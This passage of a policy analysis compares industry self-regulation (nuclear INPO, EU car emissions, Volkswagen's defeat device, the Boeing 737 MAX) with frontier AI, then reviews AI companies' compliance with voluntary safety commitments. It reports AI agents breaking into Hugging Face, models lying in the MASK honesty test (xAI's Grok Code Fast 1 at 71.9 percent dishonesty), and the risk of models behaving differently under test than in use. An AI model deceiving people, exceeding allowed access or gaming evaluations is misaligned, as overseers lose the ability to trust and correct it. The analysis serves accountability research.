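In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within months the utilities that ran America's nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, to inspect one another. The title of Joseph Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the risk the utilities shared that a serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

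INPO sends teams to examine how each plant operates and keeps their findings private. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes Ho Nieh, chair of the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calling the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". An executive may well tell visiting colleagues about a problem that he would keep from an official who could fine him. The visitors are also hard to fool if they have run reactors themselves.

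INPO's findings are private, but they still put pressure on a plant because its owner's executives take part in the programme. Top executives representing every American nuclear station are active in INPO. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Michael Morris, then chairman of the utility American Electric Power, called their involvement "the key to the success of INPO". King and Lenox note that revealing a laggard's relative performance in a closed meeting of chief executives causes embarrassment. Responsible Care also held meetings, but its members brought assessments they had written themselves.

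Insurance adds a financial penalty. Camacho reports that insurers use INPO's practices as a key reference when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. A utility that left INPO might therefore be unable to operate, even though membership is formally voluntary. Devanney also points out that under the federal law on nuclear liability, the plants in effect insure each other, so each utility could have to help pay for another's accident.

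INPO is backed by the NRC, a regulator with much greater powers. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which could then inspect the plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO rarely needed the NRC to intervene, but every member knew that it could, much as Braithwaite recommends in his theory of the "Benign Big Gun".

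How much INPO improved safety is uncertain. A year after Three Mile Island, American reactors ran about 60 percent of the time, and by 2010 they had exceeded 90 percent for three years. But running time measures reliability, which only partly overlaps with safety. Every nuclear utility is also an INPO member, so the industry, unlike the chemical industry, has no non-members for comparison. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, gives the utilities' own teams "the bulk of the credit" in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

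Safe operation also saves utilities money. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology concluded in 1998 that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. Much of what INPO asks of a utility may therefore be in the utility's financial interest, which makes INPO's record weaker evidence that competitors will keep rules that cost them money.

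It is unclear whether the arrangement will work as well with new companies as it has with its original members. By April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, another of the nine, said it was too early to commit before the NRC had settled its own oversight of small reactors. Most of the newcomers have never built a reactor or paid for an emergency shutdown, so they have less reason to think that INPO will save them money.

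The NRC plans to inspect power plants less often, and Nieh has justified this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. This is risky if, as King and Lenox suspect, INPO works because of the regulator behind it. The commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered recommending a similar institute for offshore drilling. Claims Journal reported that its co-chair wanted any such body in addition to strong federal regulation, which is a safer approach.

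### What separates INPO from the others

A shared reputation helps explain why industries start regulating themselves, but it is less useful for explaining whether they succeed. Nash, writing for the National Academies, observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public or the government distrusts. Chemical companies suffered for each other's accidents much as nuclear utilities did, yet Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, failed to make its members cleaner than companies outside it.

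INPO differed more clearly in who checked its members and what happened to those that performed badly. The table compares the three programmes with frontier AI.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Sustainable Slopes | INPO | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reputation | Strong | Uncertain | Strong | Mainly for disasters |
| Companies taking part | About 180 | 177 in its early years | 27 | Six in the White House accord |
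| Who checks them | The companies themselves | No outside overseer | Visiting teams from INPO | Outside auditors, under the accord |
| Cost of exclusion | Loss of association membership, never imposed | No sanctions | Difficulty getting insurance | None stated in the accord |
| Regulator in reserve | Present, but no formal role in the codes | Present, but endorsed the program | Can shut a reactor | Can seek fines and sue |

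The figure of 27 comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, which also says that the utilities gave INPO ample authority to press individual members for change. King and Lenox report another difference that Rees pointed out, which is that government regulation had reduced economic competition among the utilities. A utility that kept a reactor closed for an extra month of repairs had little reason to fear losing customers to a rival.

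INPO had all of these advantages at once, so we can't tell from its success which of them it needed. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King summarizes the research and emphasizes pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks on compliance, and forums where members can revise the rules. The certification studies suggest that the rules must also require results, since impartial checks on undemanding rules achieved little.

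### Which of these conditions frontier AI has

Frontier AI's clearest advantage for self-regulation is its small number of companies. Six chief executives can meet in one room and keep track of one another. But the White House accord leaves out some large developers, and nothing stops a newcomer from building a powerful model without joining. Even INPO, with nearly fifty years of experience, has had difficulty with reactor startups, which suggests that newcomers to AI will be hard to persuade.

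AI developers only partly share a reputation. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, California sued OpenAI and not its rivals, and a customer who lost confidence in OpenAI could move to Anthropic or Google. A developer can therefore gain from a competitor's embarrassment, which a nuclear utility seldom could. Developers probably do share an interest in preventing a disaster that would lead governments to restrict all of them. But that interest is a weaker reason to report each other's small failures, which is how an institute like INPO would learn about problems early.

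Breaches at AI developers are also hard to detect. INPO's inspectors can walk through a control room, but a similar inspection of an AI developer would expose its unreleased models and security arrangements to outsiders. If the inspectors came from rival companies, as peer review implies, they would learn trade secrets far more valuable than anything they could learn at a power plant. Antitrust law is another obstacle because, as King and Lenox note, it often limits how far competitors can penalize each other for breaking a common agreement.

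Responsible Care also shows the risk of letting each company fill in its own rules. A developer's safety framework resembles the chemical codes in that the developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. An auditor who confirms only that a framework exists and that staff follow it would be checking no more than the chemical industry's certification did. The accord calls for auditors to assess whether controls work, which is a better test if someone has decided how well they need to work.

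The regulators that could step in if AI self-regulation failed are much weaker than the NRC. California can seek fines and court orders, but SB 53 does not require a license to develop a model, so the state has no license to suspend. If an industry body found that a member was running dangerous tests without safeguards and told the state's Attorney General, a long court case would be more likely than an immediate shutdown.

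A developer excluded from a self-regulation programme currently suffers little beyond bad publicity. This may be the easiest weakness to fix, because it doesn't need a new law. Insurers could refuse to cover a developer that had failed an inspection, and large customers, including the government, could refuse to buy from it. But the threat would only be credible if they kept refusing even when the excluded company had the best model on the market.

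## The same industries under voluntary and mandatory rules

Comparing nuclear utilities with ski resorts can't show how much legal force matters, because they differ in too many other ways. Following one industry from voluntary to mandatory rules, or comparing two programs in the same industry, is more informative. Even then, something else has usually changed too, such as the economy, the product or the way officials measured results.

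### European carmakers and carbon dioxide

In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association, ACEA, promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of CO2 per kilometer by 2008. *Beyond Voluntary* (Milor 2025) reconstructs the confidential negotiations from the archives of the French carmaker PSA. The companies accepted this voluntary agreement as a lesser evil than a binding directive, which the European Parliament could have made stricter.

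The target applied to the association as a whole, although its members started from very different emission levels. In 1995 Daimler-Benz's cars emitted about 35 percent more CO2 per kilometer than PSA's. According to the World Resources Institute's *Transparency Issues with ACEA Agreement*, the public was never told how much each company had to contribute. A carmaker could therefore leave the emission cuts to others without outsiders noticing.

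The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010) puts ACEA's average for 2008 at 152.3 grams, 10 percent lower than in 2000 but well short of the target. Japanese and Korean manufacturers, who had promised to reach 140 grams by 2009, came within three grams of it, partly because the financial crisis changed what people bought. European carmakers had also used some of their engineering progress to make cars heavier and more powerful. Weight rose 15 percent and power 28 percent between 1995 and 2004, according to the European Commission's *Results of the review of the Community Strategy to reduce CO2 emissions* (2007).

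The Commission proposed a law in 2007. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set an average of 130 grams for new cars, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and gave each manufacturer its own target. Heavier cars could emit more. For a car weighing *w* kilograms, the target in grams was approximately:

130 + 0.046 × (*w* − 1,370)

A typical SUV of 1,650 kilograms therefore had a target of about 143 grams, and a compact car of 1,250 kilograms had a target of about 124. A manufacturer had to keep its cars' average emissions at or below the average of their targets, or pay for every gram above it. In *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, Reynaert (2020) calculates that a company whose cars still emitted 146 grams, the average in 2007, would have owed €1,280 per car, almost 6 percent of the average price.

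Official emissions, measured in a laboratory test, fell by 14 percent between 2007 and 2011, and most carmakers met their targets four years before the law fully applied. Reynaert compared the official figures with estimates of emissions on the road, based on the fuel purchases of 12,000 drivers, and found that about 70 percent of the additional improvement after 2007 existed only in the laboratory. Companies could prepare a single car for the test with tape, special tires and software, without making the cars they sold any cleaner.

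After 2007, technical progress sped up by about 0.7 percentage points a year on the road and 2.4 points in the official ratings. Reynaert used an economic model to isolate the law's effect and estimated that the law cut real emissions by 5 percent, against a target of 18 percent. The European Court of Auditors (2024), in *Reducing carbon dioxide emissions from passenger cars*, found a similar gap over a longer period. Between 2009 and 2019, emissions from new cars fell by 16 percent in the laboratory and by less than 7 percent on the road.

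The main confounding factor is tax, because several governments began taxing cars by their CO2 emissions at about the same time. Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009) attributes the fuel-saving models of the period to the coming law, these taxes and record oil prices. The recession is a less convincing explanation for the change after 2007, because it should have pushed buyers towards smaller cars and Reynaert found no such shift.

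A stricter target of 95 grams applied from 2020, and average emissions on the road then began to fall steadily. Electric cars, which many governments subsidized, rose from 2.2 percent of new registrations in 2019 to 13.5 percent in 2022. Battery cars have no exhaust emissions, either on the road or in the laboratory. But the rules also treated most plug-in hybrids as low-emission cars, and in data from 2021 these emitted 3.5 times as much on the road as in the test.

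### Sugar in food and soft drinks

Britain tried voluntary and mandatory approaches to reducing sugar at the same time. The government asked companies to cut sugar by 20 percent between 2015 and 2020 in the foods that contribute most to children's sugar intake. For soft drinks, it announced a levy in March 2016 and began charging it in April 2018. Just Food reports rates of 18 pence a liter for drinks with more than 5 grams of sugar per 100 milliliters and 24 pence for those with more than 8 grams. A company whose drink contained 10 grams per 100 milliliters could avoid the levy by halving the sugar in the two years before it took effect. The levy is less strict than a mandate, because a company can legally keep its recipe and pay.

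The government's final assessment of the voluntary program, summarized in Action on Sugar's *NEW Report*, found that the sugar content of retailers' and manufacturers' foods had fallen by only 3.5 percent. Public Health England, the agency then in charge of the program, reported that average sugar levels in drinks subject to the levy fell by 44 percent between 2015 and 2019. BeverageDaily's *Sugar content in soft drinks cut by nearly a third* (2019) reports that the total amount of sugar sold in the foods rose by 2.6 percent between 2015 and 2018, while the amount sold in the drinks fell by 21.6 percent.

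The levy doesn't explain the whole difference, because drinks are easier to change. A manufacturer can replace the sugar in a drink with sweetener and water, but sugar provides much of the bulk of a chocolate bar. Companies also removed the sugar without losing soft-drink sales, so complying probably cost them little. Sugar levels in breakfast cereals and yogurts fell by about 14 percent, far more than the average for foods, although all the foods had the same voluntary target.

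Sweetened milk drinks provide a closer comparison. They were exempt from the levy and joined the voluntary program only in 2018, yet Public Health England reported that their sugar content had fallen by 22 percent. Sustain's *PHE sugar reduction results announced* suggests this happened because people had long expected the government to extend the levy to these drinks. If the companies were trying to prevent that, the threat of a levy reduced sugar about half as much as the levy itself. The comparison is rough, since milk contains natural sugar and the manufacturers had less time. In November 2025 the government did announce that it would extend the levy to milk drinks from 2028.

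### Two factory safety programs in Bangladesh

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 garment workers. Clothing companies responded with two five-year programs to inspect their suppliers' factories and have dangerous ones repaired. H&M, Primark and other mostly European brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with trade unions. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety.

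The Accord gave unions a share in running the program and let them take brands to arbitration, with decisions that courts could enforce. The Alliance gave unions no comparable power. *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility* (Donaghey and Reinecke, 2017) uses the contrast in its title to distinguish the two programs. But the legal difference was one of degree. Fasterling, a law professor, points out that companies joined both programs voluntarily and that Alliance members also took on binding duties, including a duty to fund the program.

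In 2016 the unions brought arbitration cases against two brands for failing to get factories repaired quickly enough. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million.

The two programs nevertheless reported similar results by late 2018, with about 90 percent of defects repaired under the Accord and 93 percent under the Alliance. Both figures are self-reported, and the Alliance counted only factories still in its program, so suspending a factory that had made few repairs raised its figure. NYU's *Five Years After Rana Plaza* concludes that both programs had improved conditions in many factories, though neither solved every problem. NYU Stern (2017) estimated that together they covered only about 63 percent of workers in factories producing for export.

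In *Binding Power*, Anner (2018) credits the Accord's results to its legal force, the unions' role, and brands' duty to stop buying from unsafe suppliers. The Alliance also cut off unsafe factories. A factory owner who could lose Walmart's orders had a strong reason to install fire doors, whether or not Walmart could be taken to arbitration. The similar repair rates are therefore weak evidence about the effect of legal force, because the owners who had to make the repairs faced much the same penalty under both programs.

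The comparison also has a selection problem. Many American retailers refused to sign the Accord because it was binding, so the companies that did sign may have been more committed from the start. Many factories supplied companies in both programs, which makes the results harder to separate. The programs differed most clearly in how long they lasted. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, while brands and unions renewed the Accord that year and again in 2021, and then extended it to Pakistan.

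### The EU disinformation code

In 2018, Facebook, Google, Twitter and other online platforms agreed to a European code of practice against disinformation. They strengthened it in 2022, and it now contains 43 commitments and 128 measures, according to the Transparency Centre, the code's public website. One aim is to stop people who spread disinformation from earning advertising revenue. Twitter left the code in May 2023, seven months after Elon Musk bought the company. The European Commission could not penalize Twitter for leaving because the code was voluntary.

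Three months later, the Digital Services Act (DSA) began to apply to the largest platforms. It requires them to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. On July 1, 2025, the code became a recognized code of conduct under the DSA. Platforms can still choose whether to sign, but the European Commission may treat full adherence as an appropriate way to reduce risk, and the annual independent audits that the DSA requires now cover compliance with the code's commitments.

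Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part* reports that every major platform except X (formerly Twitter) agreed to this change. However, signatories choose which commitments to accept, and Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would drop its fact-checking commitments before the code gained its new status. Anthropic's thin filing under SB 53 fits the same pattern of companies promising less when their promises have legal consequences.

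X was still bound by the DSA after it left the code. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million under the DSA, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data and for shortcomings in its register of advertisements. The code also covers data access and advertising.

The first reports under the new arrangement date from March 24, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced signatories' first reports under Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). EU DisinfoLab (2026), a research organization, still doubts that a voluntary code can credibly address problems that stem from platforms' business models.

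It is too early to say whether the new status has reduced disinformation, and there may be no good baseline for comparison. IRIS Legal Observations' *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* reports that in 2025, when the code was seven years old, officials asked signatories to implement "structural indicators" meant to track how much disinformation spreads. Musk's takeover also complicates the comparison, because it changed X's policies before the DSA applied.

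### How Volkswagen passed the test

American law limits how much nitrogen oxide a car may emit, and a manufacturer can't sell a model without a certificate from the EPA. The test for the certificate took place on rollers in a laboratory and followed a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected this pattern from clues such as the car's speed and the steering wheel's position. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

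About 480,000 cars in the United States had the software by the time Volkswagen admitted to it in September 2015. The official test had not detected it in six years of sales. Researchers at West Virginia University, hired by an environmental research group, found the discrepancy by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. When California officials followed this up, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a repair that did not solve the problem. It confessed only after regulators made clear that they would not certify its models for the next year. Regulators could make Volkswagen confess because they had the power to keep its cars off the market, but they had no reason to use that power until outsiders gave them one.

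Volkswagen's deception was illegal, while much of the gap in CO2 emissions came from carmakers exploiting loopholes in the test. In both cases, companies knew exactly how officials would measure them and could make a car behave differently during the test. Reynaert notes that most European carmakers did not comply with limits on local pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. A European Parliament evaluation blamed the governments of car-producing countries for failing to detect and respond to the gaming in time.

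The EU has since improved the measurements. A new laboratory test, mandatory for new models from 2017, closed about half of the gap between laboratory and road results. Every new car registered since 2021 must also have a meter that records its actual fuel use. Official checks have improved less consistently. The European Court of Auditors found that German officials had attended tests on 79 vehicles in 2020 and 2021, while Italian officials had attended two and Dutch officials none. This was partly due to the pandemic. Even so, the fuel meters seem the more dependable reform, because they record fuel use whether or not officials carry out checks.

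### How Boeing staff certified the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration must approve every new American airliner, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft far better than most officials do, but they also work for a company that wants it approved quickly.

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. To counteract this, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS could originally move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the software operate at lower speeds. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single fault could make it force the nose down repeatedly. This happened on two flights, in October 2018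 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. Part of the reason was that two of Boeing's technical pilots had misled the FAA group that decided what training pilots would need, as Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department. As a result, the manuals left MCAS out. Boeing had a financial interest in keeping the training short because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots needed time in a simulator.

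Boeing's employees could also find it hard to act for the FAA. A congressional investigation published a 2016 company survey of the staff in this role. 39 percent of respondents had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the appointment of these employees and prohibited managers from interfering with their work.

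These failures don't show that delegation is always a mistake. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' staff for decades, and no passenger died in an accident on a scheduled American airline between February 2009 and April 2018. Without delegation, the FAA would have had to compete with Boeing to hire many more engineers. Delegation is most dangerous when a regulator delegates so much that its own staff no longer know which questions to ask. INPO avoids some of this danger because its visiting experts don't work for the plant they are inspecting.

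Larger penalties would probably not have prevented either scandal, because people who expect to keep a secret have little reason to worry about the size of the fine. Volkswagen agreed in 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, and Boeing's 2021 settlement cost it $2.5 billion. Both sums are thousands of times SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation.

### Legal force, measurement and equal treatment

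The effect of legal force is hard to isolate because other features of the rules often changed with it.

| Case | Penalty | Target | Measurement | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European cars, before and after the 2009 law | None, then up to €95 per excess gram per car | One for each association, then one for each manufacturer | Same laboratory test | Members of the associations, then all large manufacturers |
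| British foods and soft drinks | None for foods, a levy for drinks | A 20 percent cut for foods, sugar thresholds for drinks | Sugar content | Willing food companies, all large drinks companies |
| Bangladesh Alliance and Accord | Arbitration under the Accord | Repair of defects in both | Outside inspections in both | Members only in both |
| Disinformation code, before and after July 2025 | None, then the DSA's fines in the background | Largely the same text | Platforms' own reports, then audits as well | Signatories only, though the DSA covers all the largest platforms |

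A law, or a credible prospect of one, seems to account for most of the extra effort. Carmakers and drinks companies both responded much more strongly to a law than to a voluntary target, and did so before they owed any money. Even the voluntary programs that made progress were usually adopted under the threat of a law. ACEA's members were trying to avoid a directive, and the makers of milk drinks may have been trying to avoid the levy.

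How much good that effort did depended mainly on how well official measurements matched real use. A drink contains the same amount of sugar in a laboratory as at home, so a company could lower its official figure only by removing sugar. A car can perform much better in a test than on the road, and about 70 percent of the carmakers' additional progress appeared only in tests. In Reynaert's model, better testing and enforcement would have cut CO2 much more. They would also have cost companies and buyers more, which helps explain why car-producing countries did not insist on them.

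The effect of clearer targets and equal treatment is harder to estimate. Carmakers received individual targets and became liable for penalties at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the targets would have achieved alone. The individual targets probably mattered, because a collective promise lets each company hope that the others will do the work. ACEA could have published a target for each member without any law, which would have been a useful test of how much legal force adds.

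Treating rivals equally can also weaken a rule. The EU based its CO2 targets for cars on weight, partly to spread the burden fairly among manufacturers. Germany, whose companies made heavier cars, had lobbied for this kind of allowance. All the manufacturers could accept the resulting rule, but Reynaert estimates that it cut real emissions by 5 percent, and that one flat target would have cut them by 11 percent.

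Tests of AI models are more like the car test than like measuring the sugar in a drink. A developer runs them under artificial conditions, usually knows in advance what they involve, and wants to predict how the model will behave outside those conditions. The developer also employs most of the people who understand the model well enough to test it, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. A law that makes a developer follow its own testing policy may therefore produce more passing results without making the models safer, unless someone outside the company can compare the results with how the models behave in use.

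## How far AI developers have done what they promised

Almost everything outsiders know about whether AI developers kept their early promises comes from what the developers chose to publish, whereas European carmakers at least had to submit their cars to an official test. Researchers have scored the developers using this published material. The scores are useful for comparing companies but much less useful for judging whether a promise changed what a company did.

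### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues produced the most thorough assessment of the commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden White House. Because the wording was often vague, with promises such as "protecting children", they divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text. For example, the commitment on protecting model weights became three indicators: whether a company stores the weights securely, has a program to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it.

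Two of the researchers separately assessed each company, using only evidence the company had published by the end of 2024 and ignoring press reports and leaks. They agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators and came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple, which signed only in July 2024, came last with 13 percent. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. The table shows the average for each commitment, with a separate average for those six.

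| Commitment | All 16 companies | Six forum members |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 100% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | 81% |
| Research societal risks | 55% | 75% |
| Share safety information | 53% | 83% |
| Test models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 35% | 67% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 35% | 50% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 75% |
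| Protect model weights | 17% | 44% |

The watermarking score overstates how well the industry has done, because half the companies made no models that produce audio or images, and most of those passed automatically. The weight-security figure is also uncertain. The abstract gives 17 percent, with 11 companies at zero, but the results section gives 22.9 percent. The figures differ because the paper's text lists Palantir among the 11 companies at zero, while its score chart puts Palantir at 100 percent.

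These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero for security. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues accept that publishing too much about security could weaken it, but argue that at least one company met each of the three security indicators, which suggests that the others could reveal more without much risk.

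The method can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A year after the first signing, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher quoted in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, said that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for reporting flaws, but their programs excluded jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training. All three later received the point for including AI systems in these programs.

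A low score doesn't always mean that a company broke a promise. The July 2023 version of the commitments covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", so on a strict reading, a signatory whose best model was less powerful than its rivals' had promised nothing about that model. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model regardless, which is closer to what the public probably thought the companies had promised.

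The scores also can't show whether signing made a difference. Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69 percent, against 45 percent for those that signed in the second. Forum members averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the rest. The two comparisons are nearly the same, because the first round consisted of all six forum members and one other company, Inflection. Inflection scored 37 percent, much like the later signatories.

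Forum membership may have helped, since the forum publishes guidance on meeting voluntary commitments. But its members also include some of the world's richest companies, and Amazon and Meta joined only seven months before the scoring ended. Wang and colleagues suspect a selection effect, in which the first-round companies' practices already fitted the commitments better. Testing this would require scoring what the same companies had published before July 2023.

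### Election promises

In February 2024, 27 technology companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok, signed the AI Elections Accord. They made eight pledges about deceptive AI content in elections, including pledges to detect it, label it and be open with the public about their policies. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examined what the companies reported over the following year. The center, a law and policy institute, accepted their claims without checking them because the accord gave outsiders no way to verify them.

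The companies had three chances to report on their pledges. When Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to them in May 2024, 85 percent gave him some information. Fewer than half submitted an update for the accord's own website, and 12 of the 27 answered the Brennan Center in December. Across all three, the reports that companies submitted covered an average of 66 percent of the pledges. Some answers gave almost no detail. X, for example, told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation but described no specific measures.

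Companies may have answered Warner more often because a senator can hold hearings and write laws, which would be a mild regulatory threat. But the Brennan Center wrote after the American election and asked only for information that companies had not already given, so some of them may have had nothing to add. Whatever their reasons, companies that did not reply did a poor job of keeping the accord, which included a pledge of transparency.

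### The Seoul commitments and later scorecards

One part of the Seoul commitments of May 2024 is easy to check because it had a deadline. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) required each signatory to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025) gave the threshold for a test of virology knowledge as "X%" instead of a number.

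Four more companies joined after the summit. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, still had no published framework in November 2025, nine months after the deadline.

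The signatories promised to publish a framework and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Outsiders can check whether they keep the second promise only if the thresholds are clear, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most are not. The paper scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

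A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. This is more informative than the low scores against aviation's standards, which are unsurprising because aviation has had decades to develop its practices. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. A developer that has promised to consider a pause can therefore keep its promise without pausing. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the vague wording makes it difficult to determine whether companies have kept their commitments.

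No one has properly audited compliance with the frameworks across the industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says outside assessments are scarce because most frameworks are new, little information is public and there are no standardized audits.

For the newest scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

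The index grades companies on how responsibly they behave overall, so a company can fail without breaking a promise. DeepSeek, for example, signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments. The grades also reflect the reviewers' demanding standards, and several reviewers are prominent advocates of stricter AI policy. The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

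### xAI's honesty threshold

Scorecards mostly count what companies say about themselves. Disputes over particular releases show what developers do when a rule is inconvenient. However, the public learned of the three best-known disputes from 2025 and early 2026 largely through The Midas Project, which looks for violations, so these cases can't show how often developers break their rules.

xAI's rule is the easiest to check because it contains a number. In its Risk Management Framework of August 20, 2025, xAI (2025) made its criterion for deploying a system "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". The MASK test first records a model's response in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then finds out in a separate, neutral setting what the model believes. A response counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief.

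xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days later, reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9 percent. xAI said it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns".

Gallagher presents this as a claim that the threshold did not apply to a coding model. The card makes a weaker argument, saying only that the result is not worrying and never mentioning the threshold. The framework contains no exception for coding models, and xAI could easily have added one, since it published both documents in the same week. The card also weakens its own defense by explaining that xAI ran the test because people could use the model for general chat. Judging by the companies' own documents, this is the clearest breach of the three.

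It is less clear how much the breach mattered. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the danger of a catastrophically misaligned model. If so, the rule xAI broke gave people little protection. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with models that can act, such as coding agents, than with models that only talk. *Grok Code Fast 1*, Microsoft's catalog entry for its cloud customers, says that Microsoft's tests found the model less safe than others it had evaluated and offered directly.

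xAI's later models mostly met the threshold, sometimes narrowly. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives that model's dishonesty rate as 47 percent when it reasons before answering and 63 percent when it doesn't, so whether it passed depends on the setting. Gallagher puts Grok 4.1 Thinking at 49 percent. xAI (2025) then kept the same limit in the framework it wrote to comply with California's SB 53.

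In April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* reported a rate of 27 percent on a modified version of the test. It gave no score for the mode in which several copies of the model work together, because the test interferes with the instructions each copy receives. xAI released that mode anyway, and without a score, nobody outside the company can tell whether it met the threshold.

### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

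*GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's safety document for the coding model it released in February 2026, describes the launch as the first that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, "activating the associated safeguards". Gallagher argues that, under that classification, the safeguards should have included protection against misalignment. According to Gallagher, OpenAI concedes later in the document that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

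OpenAI argued in its defense that it owed these safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it couldn't reliably measure. On this reading, a developer that can't measure the ability could keep releasing more capable models without ever having to say that the safeguards were required.

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the "High" level in cybersecurity, but it treated the model as if it had. It could have made the same cautious assumption about autonomy, and its reply does not explain why it didn't. The most obvious difference is that safeguards against a model's own misbehavior are less developed than those against malicious users, so they would probably have been harder to put in place before the release.

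OpenAI also treated a later model as "High" in cybersecurity. That model's document, *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, has a section on misalignment and internal deployment alongside its other security measures. OpenAI evidently considers the subject relevant to that classification, as its critics had argued, but this doesn't settle what the earlier wording required. OpenAI reinterpreted that wording in a way that was convenient for it. Its case is still less damning than xAI's, because it adopted some safeguards that it could have avoided by waiting for proof.

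### Google's Deep Think update

In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google commits to re-evaluating a model when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that reasons longer about hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent.

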